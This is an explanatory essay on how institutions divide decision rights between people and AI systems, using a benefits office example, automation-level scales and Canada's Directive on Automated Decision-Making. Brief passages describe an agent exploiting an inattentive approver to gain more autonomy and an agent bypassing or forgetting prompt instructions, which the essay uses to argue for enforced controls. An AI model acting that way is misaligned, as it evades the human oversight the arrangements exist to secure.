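# Dividing Decision Rights Between Humans and AI Systems by Decision Type and Stakes

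## Decision rights and the history of dividing them between people and machines

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given kind of decision and have it take effect. Every organisation divides these rights among its members. For example, a bank lets a branch manager approve loans up to a certain sum, and a hospital lets only some of its staff prescribe medicines. Institutions that use artificial intelligence (AI) must also decide what authority to give software. They may limit an AI system to answering questions, have it prepare decisions for a person to sign, or let it act unless someone intervenes. They may also keep some decisions from it entirely.

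Suppose a public office pays income support. Its rules let a caseworker grant or refuse a claim, but only a senior official may end a payment that is already running. When the authorized person decides, the office carries out the decision and the rest of the staff treat the matter as settled. A colleague who has read the same file and formed a better judgement can argue for it, but the argument alone does not change what happens to the claim. The official who decides must also explain the decision to the claimant, defend it on appeal and take the blame if it was wrong.

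Software can hold a decision right in the sense that an office treats its output as the decision and pays accordingly. It cannot appear before an appeal tribunal, so the duty to answer stays with a person or the office. Its right would also have limits, as a person's does. Herbert Simon's 1951 definition of authority, which *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) takes as its starting point, included such limits. Under that definition, a worker lets a boss choose what the worker does, but in general only from a restricted set of actions, the worker's "area of acceptance". An office could restrict an AI system in the same way, for instance to claims below a certain sum.

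### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Formal and real authority often belong to different people. Shareholders formally control a company's board but have limited influence over it, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose.

Suppose the benefits office adds an AI system that reads each file and proposes a grant or a refusal. A caseworker must sign every letter, but she has 200 files a day and two minutes for each, so she signs what the system proposes. The system's proposals determine who gets the money, even though she formally decides every claim.

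The mechanism in Aghion and Tirole's model is simple. A superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects, at some cost to themselves. The superior learns which project is best with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. If the superior has learned the answer, she picks her own favourite and ignores the proposal. If she has not, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. Her expected payoff is

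u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of her own investigation. The subordinate's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability (1 − E)·e. If the caseworker properly investigates one file in ten, and the system has a usable proposal for 95 files in 100, its proposals settle 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, of the claims. Her formal authority still covers all of them.

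A caseworker need not be lazy for this to happen. In the model, her gain from looking harder is (1 − eα)·B. If the system always has a proposal (e = 1), that gain is half of B when proposals are worth half as much as her own informed choice, and a twentieth of B when they are worth 95 percent as much. She therefore has less reason to check a better system. Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior loses real authority when she has many subordinates to watch or when a decision is urgent, and a backlog of claims creates both conditions.

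Part of the theory does not carry over to software. For Aghion and Tirole, the main benefit of giving up formal authority is that a subordinate who does not fear being overruled works harder to find good projects. A program reads a file just as thoroughly when officials keep rejecting its proposals, so the office does not get this benefit by giving it the right to decide. Their account of how the person with formal authority can lose actual control still applies.

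Some of that control may pass outside the office. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off. The office can change the system's instructions and the workflow around it, but not the vendor's earlier training, which Park calls "stacked delegation". Using management scenarios, Park tested Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training (training towards values such as safety and honesty). After the training, the model was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, but Park had no versions from before alignment training to compare them with and could only infer the cause.

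Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring who holds real authority by, among other things, counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. This count is hard to interpret. If caseworkers overturn one in a thousand of a system's proposals, the system may be very good, or the caseworkers may be approving its proposals without opening the files.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. A caseworker shows it if she signs a refusal that the payslip in front of her contradicts, or if she overlooks a claimant's reported illness because the system raised no alert. She is acting sensibly, however, if she skips a check that would take more effort than it is worth. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which they said can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased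 decisions. A column in The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, gives the example of drivers who follow their satellite navigation into rivers. Experiments on officials and other professionals who work with AI advice have since measured automation bias more closely.

Either way, the caseworker answers for the letter she signed. The same column cites Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 term for a person in this position, the "moral crumple zone". The caseworker takes the blame when the larger system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

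### Capability, range of action and autonomy

How well a system performs does not determine how much it may decide. This matters most for AI agents, which plan and act over several steps using software tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat this as a design decision separate from capability. An agent that scores well on every benchmark still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

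Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of actions open to an agent, which depends on its tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has a narrow range of action, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent that can browse the web, write code and edit documents has a wider range but less autonomy if it regularly stops to ask for feedback. To show that autonomy can be set independently, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), would work at different levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. Two levels up, the agent plans and does the research, and the user can comment on the plan but cannot take control.

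The benefits office could likewise buy a system able to settle a claim from application to payment and use it only to draft letters. The opposite case is probably older and more common. A short script that stops a child's payment on a certain birthday has almost no capability, yet it makes that decision alone, every time, with immediate effect.

Authority differs from all three properties because it depends on what the institution recognises, not on how engineers built the software. An agent with the password to the payments database can end a payment, but it has no right to do so until the office grants it that right.

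### From Fitts's list to the four-stage model

Engineers worked on dividing labour between people and machines long before modern AI, and they usually called the subject automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform.

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at". Thomas Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives entries from both lists. People are better at storing information for long periods and recalling the right parts of it, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly to control signals, applying great force smoothly and precisely, reasoning deductively, and storing information briefly and then erasing it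 completely. Some of these entries are out of date, since today's AI systems learn from examples and can recall a great deal. Even with better entries, a list of abilities can help an office decide who should do a task, but not who may overrule the result or who must answer for it.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer doing part of the work. The scale challenged the prevailing view at the time, which, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, was that a system was either automated or not. In the wording that later became standard, the computer offers no help at level 1 and the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few,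 and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The kind of change from one level to the next varies across the scale. Up to level 4, the person makes the decision and the computer does more or less of the preparation. Between levels 5 and 6, the default changes, meaning what happens if the person does not respond. If a caseworker goes home without responding, a level 5 system leaves the refusal letters unsent, while a level 6 system sends them. From level 7 upwards, the computer has already acted, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person learns about it.

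Critics complained that the scale didn't help designers choose a level, though its inventors had never meant it to. Shneiderman (2020) objected to placing automation and human control on a single line. He gave each its own axis and argued that designers should seek a high degree of both. In the benefits office, a system could assemble the evidence, work out the entitlement and draft the letter without help, while the caseworker kept full power to change any of it.

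Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) had already made the scale more flexible in another way, by allowing a different level of automation for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The benefits office might let software fetch a claimant's payroll records and add up her income with nobody involved, have a caseworker decide whether to grant the claim, and then let software send the money, so no single level would describe the whole process.

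Endsley and Kaber's 1999 study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gave experimental reason to look at the functions separately. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the execution of actions helped performance most while everything worked, but it left people worse at recovering after a failure. Performance was significantly worse when person and machine generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The software was very different from a present-day AI system, so the study does not show how officials would perform with one. Still, its results make it hard to believe that a single number could describe how automation affects the people who work with it.

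The four functions describe work, and assigning the work does not automatically settle who has authority. The software that fetches the records also determines what the caseworker sees, so an office that automates only the first two functions may have given away more real authority than it intended. For this reason, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) lists who performs each activity in a research project and, separately, who may approve, redirect or stop it. It notes that role names in multi-agent AI systems tend to blur this distinction, since an agent labelled "critic" may find a fault but have no authority to halt the work.

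### In, on and out of the loop

Much public discussion uses a shorter vocabulary. A human is "in the loop" when the process waits for a person to act, "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when nobody takes part in the individual decision.

The first label covers very different jobs. A benefits office might have three people without whom no letter goes out. One types missing addresses into the files. Another releases the day's 300 decisions with a single click, and can refuse only the whole batch. A third reads each file and may replace the system's proposal with her own decision. All three are in the loop, but only the third has the right to decide an individual claim. Even her right may mean little in practice. Zheng and colleagues count human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence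 and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it upwards. Otherwise, they warn, the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to the Straits Times column. This gives senior engineers formal authority over the code, but their real authority depends on how much of it they have time to read.

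"On the loop" is no more exact. The person watching may be able to stop a single refusal or only switch off the whole system, and she may have a day to object or a few seconds. The label also doesn't specify who takes over when she is ill.

"Out of the loop" has two meanings that are easy to mix up. In debates about weapons or public administration, it usually means that no person decides the case. Endsley and Kaber used it for the trouble people have stepping back in after automation has been doing the work. An official can be out of the loop in their sense while formally in charge of everything. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as ones in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

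A usable description of decision rights must name who may start a decision, who advises, who decides, who carries it out and who may veto it. An arrangement is a fixed division of these roles between people and an AI system. Common arrangements range from reserving decisions for people to letting the system decide alone, with people checking afterwards. The description must also state the default, which is what happens if nobody acts, because an office that has assigned every role can still send out refusals only because someone was on holiday.

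## The six arrangements and the authority each one gives

The benefits office could divide its claims work between caseworkers and an AI system in six ways. In human-initiated consultation, the system contributes only when a caseworker asks, and she decides. In recommendation, the system proposes a decision on every claim, and the caseworker makes and carries out the decision. In approval before action, the system prepares the action and carries it out only after she consents. In exception handling, the system decides ordinary claims, and people decide the claims it refers to them and any they take back. In audit after action, the system decides every claim, and people later check a sample or the overall pattern of decisions. In a reserved decision, only a person may decide, whether or not the system may advise.

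The table shows who does what under each arrangement and what the default is. A veto here means the power to stop a particular decision before it takes effect.

| Arrangement | Starts | Frames the options | Decides | Carries out | Can veto | Answers for the result | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-initiated consultation | Caseworker, by asking | Caseworker, partly through her question | Caseworker | Caseworker | Her superior | Caseworker | The claim waits |
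| Recommendation | System, on every claim | System | Caseworker | Caseworker | Her superior | Caseworker | The claim waits with a proposal attached |
| Approval before action | System | System | Caseworker, by consenting or refusing | System | Caseworker | Caseworker who consented | No letter goes out |
| Exception handling | System | System | System for ordinary claims, caseworker for exceptions | System for ordinary claims, caseworker for exceptions | Caseworker, if she pulls the claim back in time | Head of the scheme for ordinary claims, caseworker for exceptions | Ordinary decisions take effect, referred claims wait |
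| Audit after action | System | System | System | System | Nobody, though an auditor can reverse the decision later | Head of the scheme | The decision stands |
| Reserved decision | Official | Official, or the system if it may advise | Official | Official, or staff on her order | Her superior | Official who decided | Nothing changes |

Whoever frames the options chooses which outcomes and supporting evidence the decider sees. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents in supply chains, treats a firm as delegating authority when it lets an agent interpret and prioritise information, even before the agent plans or executes anything.

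### Consultation and recommendation

Suppose Tomas applies for income support. To qualify, his earnings over the past three months must have averaged no more than £1,000 a month. His payslips show £900, £900 and £1,500, but the last includes £600 of back pay, which the office's rules exclude. His average is therefore £900 and he qualifies. The AI system overlooks the line that identifies the back pay, calculates an average of £1,100 and concludes that he doesn't qualify.

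Under human-initiated consultation, the caseworker reads the payslips herself. She might ask the system about the rules on back pay, get a correct answer and grant the claim. The system's mistake can affect Tomas only if she asks it to work out his average. But she gets no warning of her own mistakes, because she has to suspect a problem before she asks about it. Tomas waits while she works through the files ahead of his. If he appeals, she can explain the decision from her own reading.

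Under recommendation, she receives Tomas's file with a proposal to refuse him because his earnings are £100 over the limit. She can reject the proposal for any reason, and she must still write and send the letter. But she begins with a conclusion and a figure that appears to support it, so to disagree she has to look for something the proposal leaves out. Tomas probably gets his answer sooner, but it is right only if she opens the third payslip. If she doesn't, she will have to defend the system's reason at the appeal.

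The Singapore bank OCBC uses an arrangement close to this one. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes how OCBC's private banking subsidiary prepares source-of-wealth memos, which explain where a customer's money came from. Staff used to compile these memos by hand. A set of AI agents now reads tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, and drafts the memo according to the bank's guidelines. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking the draft, and can start only when a predefined workflow triggers it. Staff check the agents' assessment of the financial documents, and designated reviewers approve the final memo.

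The bank makes two decisions here. The first, whether to accept the memo, is a case of recommendation, since the system drafts and a reviewer decides. The bank reserves the second, whether to take on the customer, for people, though the memo informs it. The check halfway through gives staff some control over the framing, because they can correct a misread tax return before the error appears in the memo as fact. IMDA gives no figures on how often reviewers change the drafts, so the case shows how formal authority is divided, but not how much real authority the reviewers have.

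### Management by consent

With approval before action, the system has already written Tomas's refusal and recorded the outcome. When the caseworker presses a button to approve the refusal, the system sends the letter and closes the claim. Automation researchers call this management by consent, because the system doesn't carry out a decision until a person approves it. It corresponds to level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

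The arrangement differs from recommendation only in who carries out the decision. This difference matters because someone who enters a decision by hand gets another chance to notice that it is wrong. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review written for the US Air Force, describes a 1999 flight simulator study of a system that loaded air traffic control's instructions directly into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the one they were flying at. Time pressure also made pilots worse at detecting problems with the automated entry. A caseworker may similarly lose a check when the software fills in the form for her.

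Approval also means little if the person giving it does not understand the proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied whether pilots could make informed decisions about the machine's proposed actions. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents and examined the effects of time pressure, display design and the type of conflict. The caseworker who approves Tomas's refusal without seeing his payslip is giving uninformed consent.

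If she is ill and nobody covers for her, Tomas receives no letter. This default is cautious for some decisions, such as ending an existing payment, which continues if nobody answers the system's request. But a new applicant such as Tomas goes weeks without income if nobody answers, even if the system proposed to grant his claim. The office therefore needs to consider how inaction affects the person waiting before it calls the default safe.

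IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. In a benefits office, this would mean holding back the letter. The office should not treat this as a refusal of the claim, though a badly designed workflow could easily do so. The office could also pass an unanswered request to another caseworker after two days, which would shorten the wait without letting the system act alone.

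An agent can also need to ask for consent less often as it is used, because one approval can cover later actions. Tencent's CodeBuddy, an AI agent that writes, tests and deploys software, asks for approval according to the kind of action, and IMDA lists its default settings. The agent may read files without asking. It needs an engineer's approval to change files, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a command on the computer can be permanent for the project or command. Network requests also require approval. For outside tools, the engineer or organisation sets rules to allow, ask or deny, and the agent must pass an additional trust check before it first uses a newly connected server.

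The permanent approvals change the arrangement because the software, rather than the engineer, has to detect when a situation is unusual. The engineer must approve a given command the first time the agent wants to run it. After that, the agent runs it unless something prompts a new check. Tencent tries to limit the danger by monitoring for suspicious variations. For example, if an engineer has approved a command that fetches a page of documentation, and a later command fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval.

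Tencent has a sensible reason for allowing this, since engineers who must approve every trivial step soon stop reading the requests. It also explains complicated commands and any side effects in plain language. For a database backup, it explains that the command won't modify the original data. A benefits office could offer its caseworkers a similar shortcut, such as a box marked "always approve refusals where earnings exceed the limit". Once a caseworker had ticked it, Tomas's refusal would go out unread, although the office's manual might still describe the process as approval before action.

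### Management by exception

In management by exception, the action goes ahead unless someone says no. Level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale is a simple version. Suppose the office gives caseworkers 48 hours to stop a proposed refusal. The caseworker could stop Tomas's letter under either form of management, but under this one the letter goes out if she does nothing within 48 hours.

An office with a backlog might have reason to prefer either management by consent or management by exception. Suppose a caseworker receives 200 proposed decisions a day and has time to read 20 of them properly. Under management by consent, if she approves only what she has read, 20 decisions go out and 180 people are left waiting. Under management by exception, all 200 go out, but nobody has read 180 of them. If she approves all 200 anyway under management by consent, the same decisions go out as under management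 by exception, but with her signature on each.

Exception handling is much older than computers. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), trace it to management writers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports. An assistant would first go through them and point out the especially good and bad departures from past averages, leaving the manager free to think about broader policy. In the 1970s, engineers gave the assistant's job to a computer. An office that adopts exception handling must decide who will identify the exceptions, as the assistant did for Taylor's manager.

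**The system.** An AI system can refer uncertain claims and those it cannot classify, provided it has some indication of difficulty. Tomas's payslips are complete and his total is clear, so the system refuses him without referring the claim. Even a machine that is close to its limits may give little warning. Olson recounts how, after an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747, the autopilot kept the wings level by applying more and more control force, which the crew could not easily see. When they switched it off, the force needed to hold the aircraft level surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

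**A fixed rule.** The office could require a caseworker to decide any claim in which one month's pay exceeds another's by more than 30 percent. Tomas's last payslip is about 67 percent higher than the others, so his claim would go to her however confident the system was. The rule is easy to explain to a tribunal. But it would send her every claimant who worked overtime in December, and it would miss a man whose employer had spread the same £600 over three payslips, because his pay would be £1,100 each month.

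Dekker and Woods's distinction between anomalies and exceptions explains this weakness. An anomaly is unexpected behaviour in the process, while an exception is a judgement about how well those in charge are handling the situation, or are likely to handle it. A threshold on monthly pay can detect a jump in pay, which is an anomaly, but it cannot detect that the system is treating back pay as ordinary wages, which is the reason a person should step in. Dekker and Woods add that designers typically set thresholds that trigger alarms too early or too late.

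**The person.** Caseworkers could watch the queue of pending decisions and pull back any that look wrong. They can use knowledge that nobody has written into a rule, but they have to know when to look. Dekker and Woods studied this problem by having four air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot work through incidents in a proposed system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio and the group could no longer establish its altitude. They considered taking control of all the incoming traffic, then controlling only the aircraft at the front, then just issuing a warning. They agreed on none of these, and one controller finally asked whether they had to do anything.

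Dekker and Woods concluded that such a supervisor is in a double bind. Early on, she lacks the evidence to justify interfering, and by the time she has it, it may be too late for her to do much. The group was very small and worked from still pictures of a radar screen without a strict time limit, so the study is exploratory and cannot show how common the problem is. The bind is less severe for a caseworker with 48 hours than for a controller with minutes. The caseworker's greater difficulty is that a mistaken refusal based on earnings of £1,100 looks just like a hundred correct ones.

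Dekker and Woods proposed that the machine should keep showing the supervisor how difficult the task was becoming, instead of sounding an alarm when it could no longer handle it. The benefits system might show that the refusal of Tomas's claim depends entirely on one payslip, and that he would qualify on the other two. The caseworker would then have a reason to open that payslip before the deadline passed.

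Staff also have to know which default applies to them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people using AI agents were unsure of their role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. A caseworker used to management by consent could make a similar mistake if a software update changed the default, and assume that a refusal will wait until she has read it.

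### When a veto exists only on paper

The person who answers for a decision should have been able to prevent it. Aviation researchers use the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for the situation where a pilot is legally and morally responsible for a flight but may be unable to override the automation. Olson gives the example of an Airbus that crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. The copilot had accidentally switched on the mode for abandoning a landing, so the autopilot tried to climb while the pilots tried to land. The design at that time did not let them override the autopilot by pushing against it with the control stick. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

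Olson describes three ways a pilot can lose authority to a machine, all with plausible counterparts in the benefits office. The design may physically prevent an override, as when the claims software locks a file after the system has decided it. An override may demand more than a person can manage, as when a caseworker has two minutes to evaluate a calculation drawn from forty documents. Or the machine may be too awkward to redirect. In one study of pilots in highly automated cockpits, more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding the automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. A caseworker who must complete six screens to change a refusal, but press only one button to accept it, faces much the same problem.

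The office can fix this by making the veto usable or by changing who is responsible for the decisions. If caseworkers cannot realistically stop the system's ordinary decisions, the head of the scheme who authorised the arrangement should be responsible for those decisions, as shown in the table for ordinary claims under exception handling. It would be unfair to hold a caseworker responsible for Tomas's refusal just because it spent 48 hours in a queue she had no time to read.

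### Audit after action

Under audit after action, Tomas may be refused within minutes of applying, without an official having seen his claim. The refusal stands unless someone reverses it, and if the office checks one decision in 50, there is a 2 percent chance that an auditor will open his file.

Auditing is better suited to finding a repeated mistake than to protecting a particular claimant. Suppose the system decides 5,000 claims a week and gets 50 of them wrong because of back pay. A random sample of 100 would include one of those errors on average. An auditor who recognised it could search for all claims with back pay and have the office correct those decided wrongly, including Tomas's. That would take a week or more, and he would have no income support in the meantime.

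The claimant could appeal sooner, but he would first have to work out what went wrong. Under this arrangement, the caseworker has no chance to object, so the checking is left to the claimant. His protection depends on whether the letter shows that the system counted £1,500 for the third month, and on whether he knows the rule about back pay.

The official's work changes just as much, because she now looks for patterns in a spreadsheet instead of handling claims one by one. When she finds an error, she needs the authority to reopen the affected claims and to have the system corrected or switched off.

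### Reserved decisions

If the office reserves the decision on Tomas's claim, an official must make it. The office must also choose whether the system may advise her.

When the system may advise on a reserved decision, the official's day can look exactly as it would under recommendation. The system proposes a refusal, and she accepts or rejects it. A manager with a growing backlog could move ordinary claims from recommendation to approval before action, and later to exception handling. But the rules forbid moving a reserved decision this way until someone with the power to change them does so. Reservation with advice therefore limits the system's formal authority without necessarily reducing its influence on the official.

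When the system may not advise, she works from the payslips and has no proposed refusal to disagree with. Software doesn't check her work for errors, and Tomas waits about as long as he would under consultation. The office also has to define what counts as advice. A program that ranks claims by suspected fraud, or highlights one payslip in red, has suggested an answer even if it never displays the word "refuse". The office might allow the system only to fetch documents and add up figures. As a compromise, the office could show the official the system's proposal only after she has recorded her own decision, and then let her reconsider.

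Some institutions that reserve a decision for humans also keep the AI system from doing any of the work involved. Dayos, a software company described in Singapore's framework, does not let its agent work on security changes at all. A rule with only the wording "a human must decide" leaves open whether the system may give advice.

### The five user roles and where they fit

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels of autonomy for AI agents, which partly overlap with these six arrangements. They name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer, in order of increasing autonomy.

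An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. This roughly matches human-initiated consultation, except that the agent may also make suggestions unasked. If it did so on every claim, it would be making recommendations.

A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can freely edit its work and take over at any point. This role doesn't correspond to any single arrangement. If a caseworker lets the agent summarise Tomas's payslips but decides his eligibility herself, the two tasks have different arrangements, and she can change them as she goes.

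"Consultant" is the role most likely to cause confusion. In human-initiated consultation, the person consults the system and then decides. Feng and colleagues call the user a consultant when the agent asks her for expertise and preferences as it works. She can also pause the agent and request changes. This role lies somewhere between approval before action and exception handling. An office that asked a supplier for a "consultation" system could receive one in which its caseworkers advise the system.

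The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue or needs permission for a consequential action, and she may specify in advance which actions need her permission. This combines approval before action for the actions she specifies with exception handling for the rest. Feng and colleagues recognise that an approver may lose interest and approve without thinking, and that an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could exploit this to gain more autonomy.

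An observer can only read the agent's activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. Audit after action resembles this role, though an auditor normally has more power. She can reverse Tomas's refusal and leave the system running, whereas an observer could only shut the whole agent down. Reserved decisions don't match any of the five roles, because each role describes how a person deals with an agent that is already working.

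The roles do not always describe the official. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system. An "approver" might therefore be software, which would not satisfy an office that requires a person's consent. The approver might also be Tomas, if he uses an agent to complete his application and approves the form before it is submitted. He would control the form but have no right to decide the claim.

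Trumpler and colleagues have other objections to such levels. They argue that a few fixed classes depend on subjective judgement and cannot follow changes in autonomy over a system's life. They propose a continuous score based on how much the user delegates to the agent, how much the agent consults the user and how much the two collaborate. In a simulation of companies ordering stock along a supply chain, the score was only weakly related to costs. Companies further up the chain did better with more autonomous agents, and those nearer the customer did worse.

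Such a score could help the benefits office notice if its system was consulting caseworkers less each month. It could not replace an arrangement, because a caseworker could not learn from it whether she may stop Tomas's letter. Trumpler and colleagues keep authority separate from autonomy, and the office can grant a different amount of authority for each kind of decision.

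## The case for sorting decisions by stakes and reversibility

An office that gives its AI system more authority over some decisions than others needs a rule for sorting them. One way is to sort them by stakes and reversibility. Stakes are how much harm a wrong decision would do, and to how many people. Reversibility is whether someone can notice a wrong decision and undo it before the harm is lasting. Under this rule, the system decides alone where mistakes would be small and easy to undo, and a person decides where they would be grave or permanent. The office groups its decisions into tiers and divides authority the same way for every decision in a tier. Canada, Singapore and the European Union have each built official policy on some version of this idea.

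### Spending attention where mistakes do most harm

The argument starts from a shortage of human attention. In its framework for AI agents, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. An office that divides its officials' time evenly among all its decisions gives each decision too little.

Suppose an AI system sends a caseworker 200 proposed decisions a day, and she can read 20 properly. Of these, 180 concern £20 refunds for travel to job interviews, and the other 20 would each end somebody's income support. The system gets one in 20 wrong in both groups, so on an average day it makes nine mistakes about refunds and wrongly proposes ending one person's income support. The caseworker catches 80 percent of the mistakes in the files she reads. A wrong refund decision costs £20, and wrongly ending income support does £2,000 worth of harm. If she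 picks 20 files at random, she prevents about £174 of harm a day on average. If she reads the 20 income support files, she prevents £1,600 for the same amount of work.

In general, the expected value of checking one decision is

v = p × c × h × (1 − r)

where p is the chance that the system is wrong, c is the chance that the reader catches the mistake, h is the harm if nobody ever corrected it, and r is the share of that harm a later correction would remove. The last term accounts for reversibility. If the office restores a payment with arrears after three weeks, r may be close to 1 for a claimant with savings. It is much lower for one who has missed her rent and lost her flat.

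Sorting by stakes and reversibility uses h and r and leaves out p and c. Its defenders can reply that the office can estimate harm before the system handles any claims, by reading the rules and talking to claimants. To estimate the error rate, the office must test the system on its own files, and the rate may change with the next software update. In the example, a wrongly ended payment does 100 times as much harm as a wrong refund decision, so the caseworker should read the payment files unless the system is at least 100 times less likely to make a mistake about payments than about refunds. The reply is weaker when two kinds of decision are closer in harm, because a modest difference in error rates could then reverse the order. It also assumes that the office has put each decision in the right tier and that small harms do not add up to a large one.

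A limit based on stakes also protects the office when its estimate of the system's reliability is badly wrong. Suppose an update on a Friday evening makes the system read every part-time wage as a full-time one. If the system is allowed to decide only travel refunds, the office will have to correct some refunds on Monday. If it is also allowed to end payments, thousands of people could lose their income over the weekend.

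Outsiders can check this kind of rule because the office fixes it in advance. When only a person may end an ongoing payment, an auditor needs a list of ended payments and a reliable record of who ended each one. She does not need access to the model or agreement with the office about the model's accuracy. Claimants can also learn the rule, and a manager with a backlog cannot relax it without anyone noticing.

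Engineers can also build such a rule into the software. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents that work as personal assistants, IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval through controls in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The benefits office could deny its agent's account permission to end payments. To do so, it must first settle which decisions the agent may not take.

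### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has one of the most detailed schemes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* first took effect in 2019 and is mandatory for federal departments. About 97 institutions count as departments, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, though some, such as the Canada Revenue Agency, are excluded by their own laws. The directive covers systems that only assist an official as well as those that decide alone. One of the guide's examples is a system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer.

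The directive sorts systems by stakes only if they take over someone's judgement, so it does not cover software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. A Canadian counterpart of the benefits office would therefore have to assess the system that proposed refusing Tomas. It might not have to assess the script that stops a child's payment on a certain birthday, although losing that payment could hurt a family just as much.

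The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The department completes it for each system that the directive covers, first at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, and human involvement depends on the level.

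| Level | Score | Expected effects | Human involvement | Who approves the system's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and easy to reverse | The system may decide without direct human involvement. People take part in quality assurance and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | As for Level I | Assistant deputy minister |
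| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and possibly ongoing | A person makes the final decision. People have a defined part in the process, review the system's output and can override it | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | As for Level III | Treasury Board |

The last two columns follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the November 2024 consultation draft for the latest revision. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments should take the exact wording from the amended directive, because the draft is not binding. The draft keeps the main division from the April 2023 version, which allowed decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, and required specific human intervention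 points and a final human decision at Levels III and IV. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the same rule for Levels III and IV, citing the 2023 text.

The scheme also adjusts other safeguards. From Level II upwards, the draft says a department must give the client an individual explanation for any refusal of a benefit, including the main factors behind the system's output. If the office's system were at Level II, it could refuse Tomas without a caseworker, but his letter would have to explain how the system had assessed his earnings, so he could see that it had counted the back pay.

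At Level III, a caseworker would have to make the final decision. The office could still have the AI system recommend a decision, or require her approval before the system acts, because the rule guarantees only her formal authority and both arrangements preserve it.

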